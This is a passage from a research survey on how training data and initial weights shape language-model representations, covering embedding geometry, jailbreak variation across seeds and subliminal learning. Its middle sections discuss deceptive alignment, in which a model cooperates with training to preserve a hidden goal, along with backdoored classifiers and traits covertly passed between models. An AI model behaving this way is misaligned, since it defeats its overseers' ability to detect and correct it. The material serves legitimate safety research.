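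The constant eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. The alternating eigenvector has an eigenvalue of zero, so it contributes nothing. Scaled to length one, the remaining cosine and sine eigenvectors put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

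The twelve months also allow waves with more than one cycle per year. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. This makes the height of the wave with $n$ cycles per year proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$, where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fall-off, so the once-a-year wave is always the largest. The twice-a-year wave bends the circle into a saddle, which earlier researchers had noticed in trained models and compared to a Pringle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open, rippled curve.

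### Tests in word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They computed the word embeddings directly from $M^\star$, so this test mainly checked whether real counts are symmetric enough for the derivation to work. The counts for both months and years were symmetric enough. US states are unevenly spaced, so they had to find the eigenvectors for states numerically, but those with the largest eigenvalues varied slowly across the map, as expected.

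Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with about two billion weights, was a harder test because the proofs don't cover transformers. The researchers gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and read its activations at the last word. As before, the activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open curve.

Most of the departures from the predictions had identifiable causes. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but Gemma placed it correctly when the prompt made clear that it meant the month. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at unusual length. The derivation predicted the relative heights of the waves better than their absolute heights.

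The theory also predicts how accurately a linear formula can recover a year or a location from the first $r$ components of an embedding. The squared error should shrink in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many components for years and four times as many for locations. The formula approximates a straight line with a sum of waves, and the error comes from the fast waves left out. For the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used to fit the formula fell at about the predicted rate.

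### The circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months by setting all the month–month entries of $M^\star$ to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order (the researchers left "May" out when choosing the plane). The dot products between months also came close to the original values of those entries.

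This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" co-occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words that vary with the time of year, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The compression to 1,000 dimensions also matters, because embeddings with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would reproduce the zeros as well. Keeping a model from learning this circle would therefore require changing far more of the text than the sentences that name two months.

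### Chords and stars

A symmetry is a way of relabelling words that leaves $M^\star$ unchanged. For months, a symmetry moves every month forward by the same amount. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the result to any finite group of symmetries and to some continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere. The embeddings then consist of the group's irreducible representations, the basic patterns from which all its other representations can be built. For a cycle, these are the sine and cosine waves.

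The main example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One symmetry moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and another mirrors the scale, which exchanges major and minor. A table for 24 chords has 300 separate entries, but if both symmetries held exactly, it would have at most 19 distinct values. Replacing each entry with the average of its equivalents explained 82% of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.

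Under the theory, the major chords can then form circles, with the minor chords interleaved in the same planes, and the counts determine which circle is largest. In Bach, the largest circle advances 150° per semitone. C and G are seven semitones apart, which makes 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns, so they end up only 30° apart, while C and C sharp are 150° apart. This arrangement is music theory's circle of fifths. After rotation to align them, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98.

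Storan and colleagues found the same circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. They predicted the circle from the model's own activations rather than from chord counts, so the result shows that the model has the symmetry, but not that its representation could have been predicted from the data.

The researchers also examined stars and constellations, which large language models arrange roughly as they appear in the sky. Spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine and cosine waves on a sphere, appeared in the predicted order in five of seven models. The evidence from text was weaker. The researchers kept only the four of 24 astronomy books whose word counts correlated with positions in the sky. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times larger than those four showed no such correlation, so a forecast from it would not have predicted the spherical arrangement.

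### What the counts leave open

The counts determine the dot products between embeddings but not the individual coordinates. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change their dot products, so the circle fits the data equally well in any orientation. The random initial weights determine the orientation, so the counts can't be used to predict which coordinates will hold the circle.

The initial weights can also affect the embeddings' shape. Word2vec usually learns two embeddings per word and fits the dot products between the two sets. As in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders, the fit alone doesn't determine how stretched the embeddings are. Karkada and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the two sets start out balanced.

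In a transformer, we would also like to predict which layer a representation will appear in. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training, starting from very small random values. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the output weights are close to $s\eta$ times a table of how often each token follows each other token. The weights that control what information a head moves grow roughly as $(s\eta)^2$, and those that control where it attends grow roughly as $(s\eta)^4$, so attention patterns form last. These formulas come entirely from word statistics, but they are identical for every layer and don't describe how the layers later become different.

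Even a correctly predicted shape can be misleading about how the model uses it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activations barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, although neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation along the circle also hardly affected the hour the model predicted. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The counts predict the positions of the seven words, but they give no reason to think the points between them mean anything.

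The same model represents the months in a circle but does not use the circle to add months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that to answer "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 units in layer 18, which the model also uses for ordinary sums. Llama differs in this from small networks trained on modular addition, which compute with waves that match the cycle.

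### Abstract and behavioral concepts

Months, places and chords have an obvious notion of distance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to categories, using the fact that words closer together in a hierarchy of nouns co-occur more often. In a simplified example, suppose the co-occurrence matrix has an entry of 0.5 for birds and fish and for flowers and trees, 0.1 for any animal paired with any plant, and 1 for each word with itself. Leaving aside the constant eigenvector, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1.3, separates animals from plants. The eigenvectors that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees have eigenvalues of only 0.5 each, so the broad distinction is stronger than the narrow ones.

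Nava and Wyart proved that this coarse-to-fine order holds for regular trees of any depth. Hierarchies of 15 words matched the prediction much better than shuffled versions did, both in word embeddings and in the output embeddings of Gemma 2B. Some of these hierarchies were under the word "cognition", so the method also applies to abstract nouns. But a model could place "deception" correctly among related nouns whether or not it deceives anyone.

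In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) derive why a language model should represent truth. They start from the idea that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the next sentence. They trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The models memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a single direction in their activations separated true from false only after about 7,500. The researchers proved that weights of the form they observed produce such a direction in a one-layer model. With more layers, some runs computed truth at the first fact and copied it forward, while others computed it only later, so the data did not determine where in the sequence the models computed it.

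The evidence that real text has this property is weak. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, and a report that a strike did not take place is not a false statement. Llama-3-8B did behave as the theory suggests. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

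Nobody appears to have derived the geometry of behavioral traits from word counts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to represent these traits: a writer's values and style stay fairly constant, so inferring them makes the text easier to predict. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make a model act evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. In OLMo-3-7B, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones still worked on the finished chat model. Evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute this order to how common and simple each trait is in the training text, but they did not predict it from counts beforehand.

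A different method comes closer to predicting how a model represents behavior. If hidden processes generate a text, the best possible predictor must track the probability of each hidden state, and researchers can calculate the geometry of those probabilities before training. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated tokens from five independent processes with three-dimensional hidden states. Tracking every combination would take $3^5-1 = 242$ dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes $5\times2 = 10$. The trained transformers used about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

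*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended this to simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. Transformers trained on the agents' joint behavior represented each agent's hidden state in its own set of directions, again as calculated beforehand. Replacing the activations for one agent changed the model's predictions almost exactly as the theory required, though not for every pair of agents tested. These calculations require the complete rules by which the agents act. Researchers have those rules for simulations they wrote, but not for the people whose writing is in a language model's training data.

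## The argument that deceptive circuits exist before training

Abram Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) raised the possibility that a network's random initial weights already contain deceptive circuits, so deception needn't develop during training. Demski first made this argument to show that one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis led to a silly conclusion, but then became less sure that the conclusion was silly.

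### What counts as deceptive

A language model that has read the same programming mistake many times may reproduce it even if it could write the correct code. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls this dishonesty and distinguishes it from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Demski summarizes Hubinger's definition in five conditions:

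1. The model contains an optimizer, a process that searches for ways to achieve an objective.
2. This objective differs from the one the model is being trained for.
3. The objective extends across many rounds of training.
4. The model understands the training process and its own place in it.
5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

Demski's argument is about a weaker condition, in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behavior. An image classifier with a backdoor comes close to this. If an attacker adds to the training data a few mislabelled pictures with a small mark in the corner, the classifier can learn to label ordinary pictures correctly and marked ones wrongly. The classifier has no goals or knowledge of its training, so it does not meet most of Hubinger's conditions.

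### The premises

Call the ordinary training process T. Demski imagines a second process, T′, which produces a network that behaves almost identically on T's examples but does harm on some others. Backdoor attacks suggest that such a process is feasible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A large random network contains many subnetworks that could do the task.
2. Training mostly selects and strengthens these subnetworks, instead of building new ones.
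3. Some of them behave well on all of T's examples and badly elsewhere. In particular, the subnetwork that T′ would strengthen is already there when T begins.
4. T has no reason to reject that subnetwork, because it does well on every example T contains.

It follows that a deceptive subnetwork may exist before training, and that T may select it.

Each premise depends on a different version of the lottery ticket claim. Frankle and Carbin's original hypothesis is only that certain subnetworks can *learn* the task from their initial weights, which supports the first premise, at least in small networks. The second premise depends on their untested conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), a survey of the evidence, judges the hypothesis well supported and the conjecture still unclear. The third premise requires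 subnetworks that already behave in a particular way before training, which is closer to a strong ticket.

The conjecture is attractive partly because it could explain how induction heads start to form, even though each part of the mechanism is of little use without the others. If a random head already attends to all earlier tokens, a crude induction head might be slightly useful alongside it, and training could then improve both. But this is only one possible explanation, so the existence of induction heads is not evidence for the conjecture.

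Demski was mainly questioning a family of safety proposals that work like a proof by induction: they assume that a network is not deceptive at the start and try to ensure that no training step makes it deceptive. If the random network already contains deception, the starting assumption is false. One commenter replied that deception has to be fairly competent before it improves performance, so training would be unlikely to strengthen a faint trace of it. Demski agreed that this could be true for some training methods, but thought that each proposal still needed to show that the network was not deceptive before training.

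### A subnetwork can exist without training finding it

Another commenter on Demski's post offered two objections. The first was that harmless subnetworks may greatly outnumber deceptive ones, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski accepted this as a possible solution if someone could work out the mathematics.

The second objection was that T′ may create the deception instead of finding it. The commenter compared this to brainwashing someone to commit murder on hearing a codeword. The person who could be brainwashed already exists, but hearing the codeword today would have no effect on them. Demski agreed that this view fits the original hypothesis, which only requires a ticket to be able to learn, and that it would remove the worry.

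John Wentworth's *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) and the discussion below it draw a related distinction between two senses in which a random network could "contain" a dog detector. In the first sense, some neuron in the full network already responds to dogs. Training could easily find such a neuron and strengthen its connections, but Wentworth thinks it implausible that one exists, because there are far too many possible functions for a random network to have a neuron for each. In the second sense, a subnetwork would detect dogs if one removed all the other connections. With those connections in place, they interfere, and the subnetwork's neurons may have no noticeable correlation with dogs, in which case nothing would lead gradient descent to favor them.

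To show how little the second meaning implies, Wentworth imagines a network with many connections of different strengths between every pair of units. By choosing which connections to keep, one can give each pair any total strength, and so produce any circuit with that number of units. It would be odd to conclude from this that the original network already contained anything useful.

The strong-ticket proofs use "contain" in this second sense. They cover any target of suitable size, so they support the claim that honest circuits exist before training as strongly as they support Demski's conclusion about deceptive ones. The proofs also require the random network to be larger than its target, so they don't show that a random language model contains a deceptive model of its own size. A model that met all of Hubinger's conditions would probably have to be large, because it would have to understand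 its own training.

Daniel Filan pointed out in the discussion of Wentworth's post that Frankle and Carbin's experiments show that a subnetwork can learn well alone, not that gradient descent finds such a ticket when it trains the full network. The subnetwork's weights may develop quite differently when the rest of the network is present. Filan also proposed comparing the tickets that emerge from training and pruning with those found by searching for a mask on untrained weights, a test that *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes. If the two were almost identical, this would be strong evidence that training selects what was already there.

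### Functions within reach of small weight changes

Wentworth proposed treating functions, rather than subnetworks, as the lottery tickets. In lazy training, where the weights barely move, the network's output is approximately linear in the weight changes, so each training example gives one linear equation the changes must satisfy. The tickets are all the functions that small weight changes can produce, a set Wentworth calls the parameter tangent space. The initial weights determine this set, and training discards the functions that don't match the data. Large networks have more weights than there are training examples, so many functions remain.

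A deceptive function can easily be among them. Take a network with three weights that initially outputs zero for every input, and suppose the derivatives of its output with respect to the weights are (1, 0, 1) for input A, (0, 1, 1) for input B and (0, 0, 1) for input C. Training requires an output of 1 for A and B and never includes C. Weight changes of (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1) both satisfy this requirement, but the first gives 1 for C and the second gives −1. If −1 is the harmful response, the harmful function is available before training in the same sense as the harmless one. T′ would add a third equation that requires −1 for C.

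T does not have that equation, however, which affects the function it finds. Wentworth, citing work by Mingard and colleagues, describes the choice among the remaining functions as effectively random. But in an exactly linear model with a squared-error loss, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest overall change to the weights. Here that solution is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which gives 0.67 for C. The harmful solution is almost four times as far from the starting point. With other initial weights, the derivatives and the output for C could be different, so a harmful response is possible, but fitting the data doesn't make a harmful function likely.

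Demski thought the brainwashing objection fitted Wentworth's version less well, presumably because the harmful function is one of the candidates that training chooses among. How much this matters depends on whether real networks are close to linear. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that linear models can't explain how networks learn new features, because the functions of individual neurons never change in them. In networks trained on modular addition, neurons that start with a mixture of frequencies end up with one, and attention heads in language models turn into induction heads. A linear model therefore leaves out much of the organization that training produces. Commenters on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also doubted that it applies to recent language models.

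### Whether the path matters

Hubinger also thinks deception is likely, but his argument doesn't require a deceptive subnetwork in the initial weights. He starts from the fact that a deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave identically in training, so the data can't determine which one training produces. Something else about the training process must determine it, and he considers two possibilities.

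With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learns first. Hubinger cited copies of BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but differed in how well they handled new kinds of examples. With low path dependence, all runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. His evidence for this includes grokking, where networks eventually find an exact algorithm whatever they did earlier, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as drawing random weights until some fit the data would. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible, along with cases in between.

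The grokking example shows that training can be path-dependent in some respects and not others. Networks trained on modular addition consistently learn waves, but the initial weights influence which frequencies remain after training and which neurons represent them. Hubinger asks whether the path affects behavior on inputs outside the training data, where two networks with differently arranged neurons may still behave the same.

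In the case of high path dependence, Hubinger imagines a model that first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is usually on the right, and later comes to understand what its trainers want. Training could perfect the substitutes or replace them with a motive to do whatever the trainers want, but Hubinger argues that both take many small corrections. Turning a substitute into a long-term goal would be quicker. The model could then work out that cooperating for now serves that goal, and its performance would improve at once.

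When path dependence is low, Hubinger's argument is based on simplicity. An aligned model has to represent a complicated goal correctly, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a deceptive model a reason to cooperate. Deceptive models need extra reasoning at every step, which would be a disadvantage if training favored fast computation, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more. Hubinger therefore guesses that deception is the default whether path dependence is high or low, but calls the account a simplified story. It assumes training so thorough that the model must fully understand what its trainers want, and it doesn't measure how strongly real training favors any of these goals.

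If path dependence is low, the initial weights hardly matter, and the architecture, data and training method determine whether a model becomes deceptive. One run would be a good guide to the next, but changing the seed would not help if the first model turned out deceptive. If path dependence is high, two runs that differ only in their seed could end with different goals. Researchers could then at best estimate how often deception occurs, unless they could predict the outcome from the initial weights, which is unlikely because early training is so sensitive to tiny changes.

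In the high case, Hubinger recommends inspecting models early in training, before they become deceptive and have a reason to hide anything. This advice assumes that deception is absent at first, which Demski questioned.

### Comparing safety-relevant behavior across runs

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much behavior of this kind varies between pretraining runs. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They started with billion-weight models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and compared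 how often the models failed to refuse.

| Models compared | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different order of safety training | 0.984 |
| Same dataset, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different dataset and pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the seed therefore affected *which* prompts succeeded much more than additionally changing the dataset did. Even the lowest correlation is high, partly because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest attacks. When Chang and colleagues removed these general differences in difficulty from a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

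They then repeated one pretraining run twice, with identical initial weights and data order. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. The two repeats differed only in the hardware's rounding, so the initial weights did not fix these weaknesses in any practically useful sense. The weaknesses did last once pretraining was over, and a model's pattern of refusals identified its pretraining run among all 75 every time, even after a new round of safety training.

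How often a model failed to refuse depended more on the data. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of safety training for 19%, although the margins of error were wide. By Hubinger's distinction, which prompts a model fails to refuse is highly path-dependent, and the overall rate is less so.

Social bias scores also vary more across seeds in individual categories than overall. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested the ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. The overall share of stereotyped preferences had a standard deviation across seeds of only about one percentage point on each of two benchmarks. But for stereotypes about physical appearance, the highest and lowest seeds were 19.4 points apart, compared with 3.9 for the whole benchmark.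 Some of this may be noise, since each answer counts for more in a category with fewer questions. The ranking of the seeds also kept changing during training, so an early score was a poor guide to which run would end up least biased.

In two other models with a billion weights, Yahia and colleagues compared these preferences with how often the words occurred together in the training text. The preferences were unrelated to these frequencies at initialization and consistently correlated with them from step 2,000 onwards. This particular tendency evidently came from the data, not from the random initial weights.

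Later training can also add variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment like those found in people). Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

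Pretraining data can also shift alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that saw more text about well-behaved AI systems scored better on alignment, while text about AI in general lowered their scores. These effects persisted through later training. Someone who knew the dataset could therefore predict the direction of the change without looking at the initial weights.

None of these experiments measured deceptive alignment. A model that falls for a jailbreak has failed to apply its safety training to an unusual prompt, which doesn't require a hidden goal. Nobody appears to have compared deceptive alignment across pretraining seeds, and models with a billion weights or fewer may be too limited to meet Hubinger's conditions. Hubinger suggests looking for deception with honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have a safe opportunity to misbehave. Giving the same honeypots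 to versions of a more capable model pretrained with different seeds would directly test whether the seed matters, provided the models couldn't tell the situations were staged.

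## Subliminal learning and shared initial weights

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from another model by training only on that model's output, even when the output has no visible connection to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. The effect occurred mainly when the two models started from the same weights. If shared starting weights are necessary, they must have a lasting influence on how a network's traits are linked to its outputs.

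### A preference passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells a model that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The experimenters discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
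4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. They then ask it for its favorite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats.

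Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning, and a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. When the teacher and student came from different base models, transfer through numbers largely failed. Two base models usually differ in their architecture and training text as well as their random initial weights, so any of these differences could explain the failure. The "shared start" in these experiments was also a fully pretrained model, so the teacher and student had much more in common than random initial weights.

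### Why learning one output changes the others

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has taken a small gradient step $\Delta$ that strengthens the trait. For any input, let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at $\theta_0$. The step changes the teacher's outputs on that input by about $J\Delta$.

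The student now takes one gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, this step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Multiplying it by the teacher's step gives

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step was in the direction that strengthened the trait fastest, so the student's step strengthens it too, or at worst leaves it unchanged. The input can be unrelated to the trait, as long as the teacher's outputs on that input have changed.

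For example, take a network with two weights. Raising them by $a$ and $b$ raises its score for "owl" by $a+b$ and its score for a certain number by $2a-b$. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1, which adds 0.2 to its owl score and 0.1 to its number score. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent does this by changing the weights by 0.04 and −0.02, which also adds 0.02 to the student's owl score.

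In a student with different starting weights, the number score might depend on $a-2b$ instead. Closing the same gap would raise $a$ by 0.02 and lower $b$ by 0.04, and the owl score would fall by 0.02.

The theorem gives a condition under which transfer should happen, but it doesn't prove that transfer is impossible without shared initial weights. It also covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps could lose their alignment with the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from its initial weights.

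### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. It has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify the digits, and its loss excludes the three extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher. It trains on images of random noise, without any digits or labels, and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

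When the experimenters then test the student's ten digit outputs, the student classifies many of the digits correctly. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and found an average accuracy of 55.3%, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. In Li and colleagues' version, students that started from the same random weights as the teacher reached 75.2%, while those that started from different weights reached only 9.5%.

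Kitkana and Arora also checked what happens after the first step by comparing each of the student's updates with the direction that would have improved its digit classification. The two were positively aligned at 78% of the steps, but with an average cosine of only 0.0075. The effect of this slight alignment evidently adds up over many steps, because when they removed the aligned part from the updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before.

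Chauhan and Shah (2026) examined how the random weights make this possible in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. The extra outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. Training the teacher leaves the weights in these sums at their random initial values, and the student starts with the same values. As the student learns to match the teacher's sums, its last hidden layer becomes more like the teacher's. The student's digit outputs can then use this layer, because their weights are still fairly close to the teacher's.

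Several of Chauhan and Shah's experiments support this explanation. Giving the whole output layer new random weights reduced the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. Replacing only the weights of the three extra outputs reduced it to 38.0%. Gradually increasing the difference between the two networks' initial weights weakened the effect until it disappeared.

The teacher's weights also had to stay close to their initial values for the student to learn. When the teacher was trained with a learning rate of 0.001, its student reached 49.9% accuracy. At 0.01, the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student performed at chance.

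In this classifier, the random initial weights act as a code. They determine how the teacher's knowledge of digits affects its meaningless outputs, and a student needs similar initial weights to learn about digits from those outputs. A language model's weights change much more during pretraining, which could erase or replace that code.

### Varying what the teacher and student share

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the random initial weights, data order, training text, size and architecture of language models. The researchers trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, and trained students on 10,000 number lists that the teacher generated. They trained control students on numbers from the same base model without the preference. Because the released weight-seed models all shared one initialization, the researchers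 pretrained new ones with different initial weights.

Weak transfer might appear only with certain training settings, so an average over all settings could hide it. The researchers counted the students that gave the chosen animal a higher probability than every control student did for the same pair of models. To see how many would do so by chance, they randomly reassigned which runs counted as controls 20,000 times. Among 6,000 Pythia students that shared their teacher's data order but not its initialization, 957 beat every control. In 95% of the random reassignments, the count was 264 or fewer.

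| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialization, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training text, but not initialization | 48% | 3.4 |
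| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across models** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The count was far above chance in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary for subliminal learning. The medians include only students that beat the controls, so they overstate typical transfer. The Pythia students trained long enough to damage their general language ability, and the gains might differ in practical use.

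In matched comparisons of Pythia models using a preference for dogs, sharing the initial weights increased transfer by about 8 percentage points compared with sharing only the data order, and by about 7 compared with sharing neither. In OLMo, shared training text seemed to help more than shared initial weights, but the three groups of mismatched models did not differ significantly.

Even in Pythia, much of what makes two copies of a model compatible seems to arise during pretraining. Changing only the data order reduced the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. The researchers also started the teacher and student from the same saved version of a model, using versions from various points in pretraining. Transfer was weak in the earlier versions and rose sharply later, at a point that differed between models. The early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly, and each student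 started with the same weights as its teacher's base model, so identical starting weights are not enough for strong transfer. If the random initial weights carried most of the signal, we might also expect transfer to be strongest early in pretraining, when those weights had changed least.

The researchers found that a version's abilities as a teacher and as a student developed separately. Some versions passed on a preference well but were slow to pick one up. A formula that multiplied a teacher score by a student score, with a correction for how close the two versions were in training, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in Pythia.

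Larger models also show weak transfer between models with different initial weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students based on Qwen and Llama trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen students chose cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student chose cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run with a single seed.

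Pythia students no longer benefited from being the same model as their teacher when they learned from its probabilities for every possible next token instead of from number lists. This signal is less hidden, because it includes the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 animal-name tokens, almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some remained between copies of the same model.

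### What carries the trait

Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026, and they disagree about how much the starting weights matter. Li and colleagues give them the largest role. They extended the theorem's reasoning to follow how matching the extra outputs changes the digit scores $z$. If the teacher and student each take one step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top (-\nabla \ell),$$

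where $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the two learning rates, $-\nabla\ell$ is the change in scores that would best reduce the teacher's classification loss, and $M$ describes how the extra outputs and digit outputs are connected through the hidden layers. With a shared start, the same matrix appears twice, and the product can never point against the correct answer. With different starts, two unrelated matrices take its place and the guarantee is lost.

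Li and colleagues call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite for transfer. Transfer isn't guaranteed without one, but it is still possible. The claim fits their digit classifier, but the Pythia and OLMo results contradict it for language models. Li and colleagues did not test it in their language-model experiments, since the teacher and student were always the same model. Those experiments did support another of their predictions, that varied inputs transmit a trait better than specialized ones. Students chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on the teacher's random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish, and 34.3% after answers to medical questions.

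Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also consider a shared start necessary. They compare the teacher to a random network whose weights accidentally connect each preference to a slightly different distribution of numbers. A student with the same connections can learn the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Shared random structure can therefore help transmit a trait. But they added the noise after pretraining, so the experiment can't measure how much of the original random weights' influence survives.

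Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that transfer depends on both models representing the trait in the same way. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behavior when added to its activations. They found that a system prompt about loving cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its number sequences, the student picked up almost no preference for cats.

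On this account, some of the vector's effects depend on its meaning and others are specific to the model. Filtering removes the first kind from the data, but the second kind still affects the numbers, and the student can best reproduce those numbers by learning the vector. In another model, the vector for cats would affect numbers differently. This explains the weak transfer between models without giving the random initial weights a special role, because pretraining also shapes these vectors. But the explanation may not cover every case, since Hadley and Gultepe found no such vector in students whose teachers were given their preference in a system prompt.

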